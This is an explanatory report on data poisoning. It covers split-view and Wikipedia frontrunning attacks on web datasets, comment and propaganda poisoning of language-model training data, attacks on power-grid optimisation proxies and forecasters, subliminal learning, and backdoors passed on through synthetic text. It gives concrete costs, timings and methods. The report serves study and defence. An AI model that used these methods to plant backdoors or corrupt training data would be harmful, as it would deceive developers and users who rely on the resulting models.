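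A frozen model goes out of date. Nelson and colleagues assumed that a spam filter would be retrained regularly because both spam and legitimate mail change. Even the maker of a road sign classifier may collect pictures from cars on the road to train the next version. Training data and operational data are then separate for each version, but not for the product over several years.

If a system has to keep learning, delaying the training can restore much of the separation. Suppose the operator of the threshold detector waits a month before training on new readings, and by then the victims have reported the three hostile inputs of 4.9. The operator labels them "hostile", which lowers the threshold from 5 to 4.225, so the attack has made the detector stricter. A bank can similarly wait for customers to dispute fraudulent payments before it trains on them. Waiting works only if somebody eventually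 notices the fraud. It also doesn't protect against the attack on SpamBayes, where the emails had the correct label from the start.

Reviewing new data before training can stop some attacks. Nelson and colleagues trained small spam filters with and without each new email, and rejected the email if it made the filter misclassify much more legitimate mail. In a small test, this caught every email from the dictionary attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not identify the emails aimed at a rival's bid, because those emails make the filter misclassify a message that has not yet arrived.

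Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, and comparing each new model with the old one on the same traffic. A limit would stop one person from casting 200 malicious votes from a single account, but criminals can buy accounts in bulk. He also suggests requiring each new model to pass a test on a fixed set of trusted examples. For the threshold detector, that set would need to include readings close to the boundary, because a detector with a threshold of 6.1 still classifies the six original readings correctly.

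Separate storage makes these checks easier. An operator who keeps new inputs out of the main training set until someone has reviewed them can discard a bad batch and go back to the previous model. Fraud detectors with delayed labels and chatbots trained on vetted feedback can therefore keep a partial separation, which is as strong as the checks between use and training. Spam filters that automatically retrain on all incoming mail and detectors that learn from their own classifications have no such barrier. Federated systems have only the server's limits on each participant's changes. Agents with memory could similarly store notes from emails and web pages separately from what the user has said. The agents that Dash and colleagues describe generally save such notes without any check and can act on them in the next session.

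## Who can write to public and shared datasets

Strangers write part of the data that a developer downloads from the web, and restricting access to her copy afterward doesn't change that. How much of the data one attacker could alter depends on where she got the copy.

### Buying expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks on public datasets and measures how much data each could poison.

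Their first attack concerns collections of captioned images. The largest they studied, LAION-5B, covers five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, copyright and privacy all discourage a publisher from handing out copies, so the publisher releases a list of captions and web addresses instead. Each developer then runs a program that downloads whatever is at those addresses that day.

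Suppose the list includes the address of a puppy photograph on a kennel's website. The kennel closes and stops paying for its domain name. An attacker buys the name and puts a different picture at the same address. The next developer to download the dataset gets the attacker's picture with the old caption, even though the published list hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer have seen different data. The attacker can't change the caption, add addresses to the list or affect anyone who downloaded the images earlier.

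The researchers looked up every domain on ten such lists in 2022 and worked out how many images an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the best-value domains first:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
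| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

(The paper's text gives a slightly higher range for the last column, 0.02% to 0.79%.) Older lists are generally more exposed, but a new one can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it. Control of 0.01% of any of the ten lists, which is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M, cost less than $60 a year.

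To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each list and logged the requests they received, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, of their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the label they wanted 60% of the time. Another version of the attack, which aimed to get an image flagged as unsafe for work, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

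Six of the ten datasets have since added a hash of each image (PubFig and FaceScrub already had them), and the most popular download program can now check these hashes. The check is optional, and it rejects any image that a website has changed, even if the website only resized it. Three datasets published after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes, and between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was on expired domains. No newer count of buyable domains seems to exist.

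### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' second attack, called frontrunning, exploits websites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site, so developers train on the complete snapshots it publishes instead. It begins making a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Moderators undo most vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random time would rarely be in the snapshot.

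A snapshot of English Wikipedia takes nearly a day to make, and the software that makes it copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. If it reached an article six hours after starting last time, it will reach it after about six hours next time. Wikipedia publishes the starting time, so an attacker can edit the article shortly before it is copied. The edit stays in the snapshot even if moderators undo it on the site half an hour later.

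The researchers tested this without editing anything, by studying 18 months of genuine edits and reversions. The attacker chooses an offset a and edits each article i at its predicted snapshot time plus a. The share of his edits that get into the snapshot is at least

A(a) = average over i of (1 − rᵢ) × eᵢ.

Here eᵢ is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest moment the software could have copied the article and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the probability that moderators undo the edit before the latest such moment. Using the earliest moment for eᵢ and the latest for rᵢ favours the defender. Most predictions were right to within half an hour, and A was 6.5% at the best offset.

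The researchers picked that offset with hindsight, and Wikipedia would probably block anyone who edited so many articles at once. A targeted attacker would need to edit fewer. At a success rate of 6.5%, he could poison 250 articles with about 3,850 well-timed edits, and he could try again on articles where he failed. Of the 35 other language editions the researchers tested, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because a smaller edition takes less time to copy and so has a more predictable schedule. The median success rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

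Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply moderators' corrections before release. Based on past edits, waiting a day would increase the share of vandalism that is removed from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the schedule.

English Wikipedia also makes up a smaller share of training data than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, according to Graf and colleagues. Most of the rest of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages.

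### Comments on other people's websites

To poison that much larger body of text, an attacker could post comments under articles on ordinary websites. Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4%. In a simulation, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through Dolma 3's software. The program that extracts text from a page kept the comment in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. For a crawled page picked at random, the chance of success is therefore

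0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

That is twice Wikipedia's share of the dataset. Graf and colleagues also used it for their estimate, mentioned earlier, that an attacker would have to try at least 100,000 pages to place 250 documents. But most of the failures in that calculation are pages without a comment section, which an attacker would skip. On pages that have one, the chance of success is about 4%, so placing 250 documents would take only about 6,300 comments.

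A real attacker would need more than that. Many sites require a login, delete spam or block automated posting, and the simulation included none of these obstacles. The crawler would also have to visit the page after the comment appeared, and other developers' filters may be stricter than Dolma 3's. Graf and colleagues found that advertisements, another way to put text on somebody else's page, do not work because the text that crawlers save does not include their content.

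### Repositories, purchased labels and copies

Developers also get data from each other. On many public repositories, anyone can open an account and upload a dataset, and users may know only the uploader's name. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) examined the risk this poses to "AI scientists", systems that carry out research with little supervision. The researchers embedded misleading narratives in datasets and offered them to AI scientists through data platforms. They used new accounts under pseudonyms, so that the supplier's reputation gave the systems no reason to trust the data, and they kept the poisoned data off the public internet. They concluded that such an attack is feasible against frontier systems. The dataset is operational data for the AI scientist and becomes training data for any model the AI scientist fits to it.

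A company that sells labels can change an example's label but not the example itself, the reverse of what the buyer of an expired domain can do. Developers can limit this by having several people label each example and taking the majority answer. If an attacker controls five accounts in a pool of 100 labellers, and one randomly chosen labeller handles each example, the attacker decides 5% of the labels. If three labellers handle each example, the attacker must control at least two of them, which happens for about 0.6% of the examples. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, that is still about 600 labels, although the attacker can't choose which. Majority voting doesn't help if the firm that collects the votes is dishonest.

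Developers often filter a dataset and publish the result under a new name. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, so anyone who buys a domain on the original list may also reach users of the copy. PubFig and FaceScrub both come with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Someone who reposts a dataset can also alter it and compute new hashes that match the altered version. Without a record of changes, a later user can't tell whether a difference from the original is a correction or an attack.

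### Recorded tampering

The evidence presented so far comes from demonstrations, simulations and calculations. There is much less evidence that anyone has tampered with a shared dataset. In a talk about the work on web datasets, Carlini (2023) said that there were some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning but almost no "real" attacks.

The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already used their first attack, namely domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M they found one, which belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none, but the search was difficult because images often change for ordinary reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million images no longer closely matched the originals. The researchers checked a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved and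 could easily have missed an attacker who replaced 1,000 images.

More recent evidence is indirect. Vectra AI, a security company, reports in a guide to data poisoning that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. This was tampering with a shared repository, but malware attacks the computer that downloads it and need not involve training data. None of the surveys Vectra AI checked included figures on how often data poisoning happens. The spammers who reported their own emails to Gmail as "not spam" remain the clearest case of criminals tampering with crowd-sourced labels.

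### Artists and protesters

Some people poison web data openly. Nightshade, a free tool that University of Chicago computer scientists released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. It can make faint changes to a picture of a dog so that an image generator's training software represents it more like a cat, while the caption still says "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when users ask for dogs. The parrot attack in the first section worked on the same principle. In the developers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one concept in a Stable Diffusion model. The developers say they want to make it expensive to train on art without permission. Other researchers have since built LightShed, which detects and removes the changes, and no company appears to have reported a model damaged by Nightshade.

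Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, aims to stop AI development. According to Futurism, it tries to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting data that will sabotage the companies' models. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that the campaign asks visitors to store the poisoned data, pass it on and help get it into training sets. A source told The Register that members of the group work for major American AI companies.

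The campaign is meant to make models worse in general, which is difficult because it takes far more poisoned data than planting a backdoor. If many supporters repost the same text, deduplication may remove most of the copies.

### Pravda pages in chatbots' search results

The best-known campaign to influence AI systems through the web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder describes one of the sites as having fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the articles were meant for machines, a tactic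 it called "LLM grooming". Its researchers were more cautious in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, where they called this the network's "potential intent".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories spread by the network, and that they had repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers. A NewsGuard statement quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) is about "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web while it answers. Those pages are operational data. If the developer blocks them, the chatbot stops reading them without any change to its parameters. Many readers nevertheless took the result as proof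 that Russia had poisoned the chatbots' training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states this as a fact, and it is also in Meduza's headline.

When a chatbot repeats a false claim, the answer alone doesn't show whether the claim came from training data or a web search, but the timing sometimes does. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who wrote a web page falsely ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated this within 24 hours. They almost certainly found the page by searching, not through training as Schneier's title implies, because companies don't retrain their chatbots overnight.

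A later, peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often than NewsGuard had reported. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, but only four of these used the site to support the claim. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, in answer to narrow questions that reliable news outlets had not covered.

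The researchers conclude that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information and that nobody had groomed them. Their results make NewsGuard's figure look high, and they criticise NewsGuard for relying on obscure questions and publishing too little of its method. But the two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist who wants chatbots to cite him would do well to write about subjects nobody else covers. The study also used chatbots connected to search engines, so it can't show what the models had learned in training.

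### Pravda pages in training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked at training data directly by searching Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, found 37 articles as of November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly release of Common Crawl holds roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it.

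It is not known whether any model has learned from the Pravda network's articles. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the opening sentences of known articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. Meta had collected the model's training data by December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab tested older propaganda instead. The model reproduced almost exactly an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

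DFRLab nevertheless says that training data "has already been compromised", citing the finding that 250 documents could train a model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger. Nothing else in the training data contradicted that association, whereas much other text contradicts Russian claims about Ukraine. Graf and colleagues' experiment with brand preferences is a closer comparison. When poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, their largest model's preference for the promoted brand rose by 11 percentage points, but fine-tuning on clean data cut the increase to about 2 points.

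There is better evidence that state media in general can influence a trained model. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese propaganda. The project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data* reports that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, matched state media, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Further training on such material made models' answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial chatbots also described China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English, though other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute to this gap. The Chinese government could have this effect without targeting AI developers because it already controlled much of what its newspapers published.

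### Filtering and deduplication

Developers can reply that they filter and deduplicate web text before training on it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, gives an unusually full account of this process. The model's developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language pages on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. They believed nobody had done this before when training a language model. Commercial developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check what they remove.

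Blocking known propaganda sites does not keep all of their content out of training data. NewsGuard argues, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*, that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains and that its stories also appear elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites, and a developer who blocks the sites will still train on those articles. *SWARM* (2026) tested a blocklist on 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that it missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model did better by judging the text itself. It scored 0.73, where 1 would mean that it found every such document and flagged no others.

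Deduplication removes repeated text, but a poisoner can vary the wording. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, deduplication did not change how many poisoned comments survived. Developers may also fail to remove every duplicate. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a widely used open dataset, and its multilingual companion. Only 58 million were distinct, because FineWeb's makers deduplicated each crawl separately.

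Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting destroyed poison meant to produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

Honest publishers also affect the data when they decide whether to allow crawlers. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in FineWeb in 2013 and 93% in 2025, with independent public broadcasters such as the BBC supplying the rest. (These figures use the outlets' 2025 labels for every year. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.) The latest jump came mostly from independent publishers blocking crawlers while controlled outlets continued to allow them. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025. In Uyghur, however, they supplied 17.8% of all pages. More than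 half of those came from controlled outlets, so a developer who removed them to filter out propaganda would lose about a tenth of an already small dataset.

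## Training data produced by external solvers and other models

A developer can avoid strangers' data by generating her own training examples with software. Power-grid researchers use solvers, conventional programs that compute answers to optimisation problems, and language model developers use other language models. The developer then depends on whoever made that software and on every file that carries its output into training. But she can sometimes prove that an example is correct, which is rarely possible with a web page.

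### Optimal power flow

A power grid operator has to decide how much each plant should produce. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts (MW). A plant in the town generates power for $50 per megawatt-hour and a distant plant for $20, but the line from the distant plant can carry only 100 MW. The cheapest workable schedule takes 100 MW from the distant plant and 50 MW from the local one, and costs $4,500 an hour. Taking all 150 MW from the distant plant would cost $3,000 an hour but would overload the line.

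Optimal power flow is this problem for a whole grid: find the cheapest generation that meets demand within the grid's limits. Engineers often solve a simplified version called DC optimal power flow. The solver minimises total cost while keeping power in balance at every bus, a point where plants, customers and lines connect. For bus k,

generation at k − demand at k = sum over neighbouring buses l of (φₖ − φₗ)/Xₖₗ.

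Each term on the right is the power flowing from k to l. It depends on φ, the voltage angle at each end of the line, and on X, a fixed property of the line called its reactance. Further constraints limit each plant's output and each line's flow. The full AC version also models voltages and the power that lines lose as heat, so it is more accurate but much harder to solve.

Operators often solve the problem every 15 minutes, according to Agah and colleagues, and the growth of wind and solar power leaves them less time to react to changes. *PGLearn* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) adds that operators may want to plan for many possible levels of wind and sunshine at once, which makes the problem orders of magnitude larger. An optimisation proxy is a model trained to quickly give the answer a solver would compute slowly. Most of the computation happens in advance, when the solver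 produces the training examples and the developer trains the model.

### How a solver makes training examples

The developer starts with a description of one grid and varies the demand at each bus. For each variation, she runs the solver and stores the demand and the cheapest generation. Many researchers use MATPOWER, a solver that runs in MATLAB, and then move the results to Python, where they train the proxy. Agah and colleagues consider this transfer a weak point because an attacker who altered the data on the way would poison any proxy trained on it.

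Real grid data is scarce because regulations restrict who may share it, so researchers also publish solved problems. In *OPFData*, Lovett, Zgubič and colleagues (2024) released 20 datasets, each with 300,000 solved AC optimal power flow problems, covering grids of up to 13,659 buses. They used two open-source programs, PowerModels.jl and Ipopt, and put the files in a public Google cloud folder. *CANOS* (2024) describes a neural network for AC optimal power flow trained on datasets of the same size, made with the same two programs. The PGLearn collection by Klamkin and colleagues is larger, with over 10 million examples, and they also published the code that generates them.

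Anyone can download these datasets, but to change the data a developer trains on, an attacker would have to get into the publisher's account or persuade the developer to download an altered copy. This is harder than editing Wikipedia, although one successful intrusion could affect every research group that uses the dataset.

### Poisoning three optimisation proxies

Agah and colleagues tested what would happen if an attacker altered solver data. They used MATPOWER to generate 200 examples for a standard 200-bus test grid. Their attacker knew the data well and had a rough idea of the proxy's architecture, which they classify as a white-box attack. The attacker could raise or lower each demand figure by up to 75%, and aimed to make the trained proxy specify more generation than the grid needed.

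The method came from an evasion attack that misled demand forecasts with false temperatures from a weather service, described in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019). Agah and colleagues applied a similar technique to training data. They computed whether raising or lowering each demand figure would increase the proxy's error, then moved the figure in that direction until it reached the 75% limit.

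Three proxy designs were trained on clean and on poisoned data, and two kinds of error were measured. The optimality gap is the difference between the cost of the proxy's schedule and the lowest possible cost, divided by the lowest possible cost. The feasibility gap is the distance from the proxy's schedule to the nearest one the grid could carry out.

| Design | Optimality gap, clean | Optimality gap, poisoned | Feasibility gap, clean | Feasibility gap, poisoned |
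|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.114 | 2.204 | near 0 | about 30 |
| DC3 | 0.017 | 2.773 | 0.10 | about 33 |
| LOOP-LC | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |

DC3 had the smallest optimality gap on clean data and the largest on poisoned data, so a developer choosing a design by its accuracy on clean data would have picked the one this attack damaged most.

The optimality gap can mislead when a schedule is infeasible, as Klamkin and colleagues point out. In the town example, a schedule of 110 MW from the distant plant and 40 MW from the local one costs $4,200, which is less than the true optimum only because the schedule overloads the line. The feasibility gaps of 30 and 33 are also hard to interpret, because Agah and colleagues don't give a unit.

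### Why the designs failed differently

The penalty design adds a term to the training loss that grows when the network's output breaks a limit. This encourages workable schedules during training, but nothing corrects a bad schedule once the proxy is in use. If an attacker cut the town's demand in the training data from 150 MW to 37.5 MW and left the stored answer at 100 and 50 MW, a network that learned to scale this answer in proportion to demand would respond to a real demand of 150 MW with 400 and 200 MW. The cost would be four times the optimum, an optimality gap of 3. Agah and colleagues' figure of 2.2 is similar, but this may be a coincidence because they do not report how many demand figures the attack lowered.

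In DC3, the network predicts only part of the schedule, and the program calculates the rest from the balance equations. The program then takes a fixed number of small correction steps, typically ten, towards meeting the limits on plants and lines. Suppose a poisoned network outputs 180 MW for the distant plant. To balance demand, the local plant would have to produce −30 MW, which is impossible. If each step moves 5 MW from the distant plant to the local one, ten steps bring the schedule to 130 and 20 MW, and the line is still overloaded. A network trained on clean data might output 104 MW, which a single step would fix. More steps would probably help the poisoned network, but they take time and can move the schedule further from the cheapest one.

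LOOP-LC prevents infeasible schedules. The network outputs a point whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula maps each such point to a feasible schedule for the current demand. In the example, −1 could stand for 0 MW from the distant plant and 1 for 100 MW, with the local plant supplying the rest. A poisoned network that outputs 0.6 instead of 1 gives a schedule of 80 and 70 MW, which costs $5,100, 13% more than necessary, but still meets demand. The most expensive schedule this network could produce, with everything from the local plant, costs $7,500.

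Poisoning therefore made LOOP-LC's schedules more expensive but left them all feasible. Its optimality gap nearly tripled, which would cost a lot of money on a large grid. The feasibility guarantee also depends on correct operational data, because it applies only to the demand the formula receives. If an attacker falsifies today's demand, LOOP-LC will produce a schedule that is feasible for the wrong demand.

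### Weaknesses of the experiment

The experiment shows that badly corrupted data can ruin an optimisation proxy, but it does not show that anyone could corrupt the data. Agah and colleagues themselves changed the demand figures, without breaking into MATPOWER or intercepting a transfer from MATLAB to Python. Their paper mentions "perturbed (attacked) generation targets", which suggests that they also changed the solver's answers, but the attack they describe changes only the demand figures.

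The paper gives no poisoning rate, but its description suggests that the attack altered all 200 training examples. The attackers who planted backdoors in language models needed a few hundred examples among thousands or millions. An attacker who can rewrite a whole dataset could do many other things, such as replace the trained model.

Agah and colleagues considered a 75% change hard to notice because most of the demand figures in their data were very small. The same change would be easy to notice in the published dataset of Lovett and colleagues, who vary each demand figure by at most 20% from its reference value. A 75% cut would reduce even the highest genuine figure to 30% of its reference value, and no genuine figure is below 80%.

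The paper does not report how much damage random changes of the same size would have done, so the benefit of computing the changes is unknown. It reports no repeated runs, although results from 200 examples could vary considerably with the network's random starting point. It also does not describe a split between training and test examples. If the researchers also altered the demand figures they used to test the proxies, some of the damage came from evasion.

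The paper's formula chooses changes that raise the error of a model with fixed parameters, as in evasion, and ignores how the parameters will change when the model trains on the altered data. A true poisoning attack might therefore do more damage with smaller changes. Adversarial training uses the same kind of formula to make image classifiers more robust. It works because a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the label stays correct. But when demand falls by 75%, the cheapest schedule changes, so the stored answer becomes wrong.

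Two of the three researchers had also helped develop LOOP-LC, the design that did best. Its zero feasibility gap follows from how it works, but an independent group could usefully repeat the cost comparison. There seems to be no later study of poisoning attacks on optimisation proxies.

### The power-balance check

A developer can expose changes of this kind by adding up the numbers. In the DC version, the flow from bus k to bus l is the negative of the flow from l to k. If she adds the balance equations for all the buses, the flows cancel, and

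total generation = total demand.

The altered record in the example has a demand of 37.5 MW and a stored generation of 150 MW, so it fails the balance check. A computer can check 300,000 records this way in a few seconds. In the AC version, generation exceeds demand by the amount that the lines lose as heat, and a change smaller than that margin could go undetected. The records in OPFData include the power at both ends of every line, so the developer can calculate the losses and check the balance exactly.

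The check is most useful for a proxy that learns to copy stored solver answers, because a mismatch between demand and answer teaches the model something false. Some proxies learn without stored answers. The training program calculates the cost of the network's own schedule and how far it breaks the grid's limits, then adjusts the parameters to reduce both. An altered demand figure gives such a network a different problem to solve, which does harm only if training leaves the network unprepared for real levels of demand. The check also needs a stored answer to compare with the demand, but a developer who has solver answers can keep them for this purpose even if she doesn't train on them. Agah and colleagues do not give the full training loss for DC3 or LOOP-LC, so it is unclear whether the check would have protected those two.

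An attacker could get past the check by moving demand between places. Suppose he changes the record so that the town needs only 100 MW and a village beside the distant plant needs 50. Total demand is still 150 MW, and the stored schedule of 100 and 50 MW still works, since the line now carries only 50 MW. But that schedule is no longer the cheapest, because the distant plant could supply everyone for $3,000. A proxy trained on many such records would learn to produce schedules that cost more than necessary.

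To catch this, the developer needs proof that a stored schedule is the cheapest. For the DC version and other convex problems, a solver can provide a dual solution, a set of prices that gives a lower limit on the cost of any schedule. In the original example, power in the town is worth $50 per megawatt-hour and each megawatt on the line saves $30, so no schedule can cost less than 150 × 50 − 100 × 30 = $4,500 an hour, which is what the stored schedule costs. For the altered record, the same prices give a limit of 50 × 20 + 100 × 50 − 100 × 30 = $3,000. The stored schedule costs $4,500, so the prices no longer prove that it is the cheapest.

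Unlike OPFData, the PGLearn datasets include dual solutions, or prices, which a developer can use to check whether a schedule is optimal. An attacker could alter the prices too, but no set of prices can prove that a wasteful schedule is optimal. A developer with a correct description of the grid therefore doesn't have to trust whoever stored the file or the solver that produced it. AC problems are not convex, so a dual solution usually can't prove that a schedule is optimal, and the developer would have to solve a sample of the problems again. If 1% of the records were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one wrong record about 95% of the time.

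### Poisoned forecasts

Most other work on poisoned grid models concerns models whose outputs can't be checked so directly against equations. The 2024 review by Agah and colleagues lists attacks on models that detect electricity theft and on models that flag faulty measurements. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that forecast quantities such as solar output. A conventional solver then used the forecasts to schedule a local grid. The attacker did not need to know the forecasting model's architecture, but did need to insert a trigger into its operational data later.

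Chen and colleagues searched for the forecasts that would do the grid the most damage, whereas earlier backdoor attacks on forecasters had aimed for an arbitrary wrong forecast. In one case, the model predicted too much solar power, so the grid did not charge its batteries in time, had to buy electricity when it was most expensive, and interrupted the charging of electric cars. On average across four test grids, the attack raised the cost gap for scheduling generation and storage from 1.3% to 18.5%. Without the trigger, the poisoned model forecast almost as well as a clean one.

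The poisoned data was also hard to spot. Chen and colleagues report almost no obvious physical violations in it, whereas data from earlier attacks sometimes showed solar power at night. Two anomaly detectors did no better than guessing. A forecasting example pairs past measurements with what happened next, and a developer can't calculate from physical laws exactly how cloudy the following afternoon should have been. She could compare the record with one from a nearby solar farm, but she couldn't prove it right or wrong by arithmetic.

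Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors generally do more damage than evasion, since the evasion attack they tested raised the same cost gap only to 10.3%. That comparison is unreliable because the evasion attack used an older type of forecaster. Evasion can also work with small changes to the input. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, looked for inputs that cause large errors in a network that predicts AC power flow on a 14-bus grid. In one test, changing the voltage at a single bus by 4% was enough to meet his conditions for a bad prediction.

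### Subliminal learning

Language model developers often train one model on text that another wrote. They usually filter the text first, assuming that harmless text cannot teach a model anything unwanted. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an exception called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment and tests how robust the result is.

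Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loves cats and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining lists without telling it anything about cats. In some cases, the student then said "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. They found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

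One explanation is that a model's internal representations overlap, so raising the probability of "cat" also slightly raises the probability of certain numbers. A student model that learns to produce those numbers may also pick up the preference for cats. No single list looks suspicious, and no list is wrong, since a list of random numbers has no correct continuation.

Nief and colleagues found the effect for more animals than the original study had, but also found it fragile. It appeared when they fine-tuned models with LoRA and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to each parameter matrix. A setting called the rank determines how many adjustable numbers the correction has. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for cats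 was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and both faded at higher ranks. The researchers did not find the effect in Llama 3.1 at all.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in fine-tuning. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%.

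To exploit this, an attacker would have to influence the teacher and hope that the developer used a suitable rank and a matching prompt. These conditions are plausible, because many developers use LoRA and many keep a model's default prompt. But a preference for wolves is very different from a backdoor that steals files. It is also unclear how far Nief and colleagues' findings apply to the GPT models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

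### Poison in synthetic text

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that when an attacker poisons a model, the poison usually doesn't spread to models that other developers train on its output. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data of 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to make them, for example, praise Donald Trump or misstate a mathematical constant. They also planted several kinds of backdoor. Then they had the poisoned models answer ordinary questions, as a developer would to create synthetic training data.

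Many of the attacks worked on the poisoned models themselves, often more than 80% of the time. But in the main test fewer than 0.1% of the synthetic answers contained the poison, and in the other tests with ordinary attacks the share never exceeded about 1.1%. The reason is that few questions touch the poisoned subject. Among more than 4 million questions from public datasets, between 0% and 0.24% were relevant, depending on the dataset and the subject. If a share q of the questions is relevant and the poisoned model gives the attacker's answer to a share a of those, the poisoned share of the synthetic data is about

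q × a.

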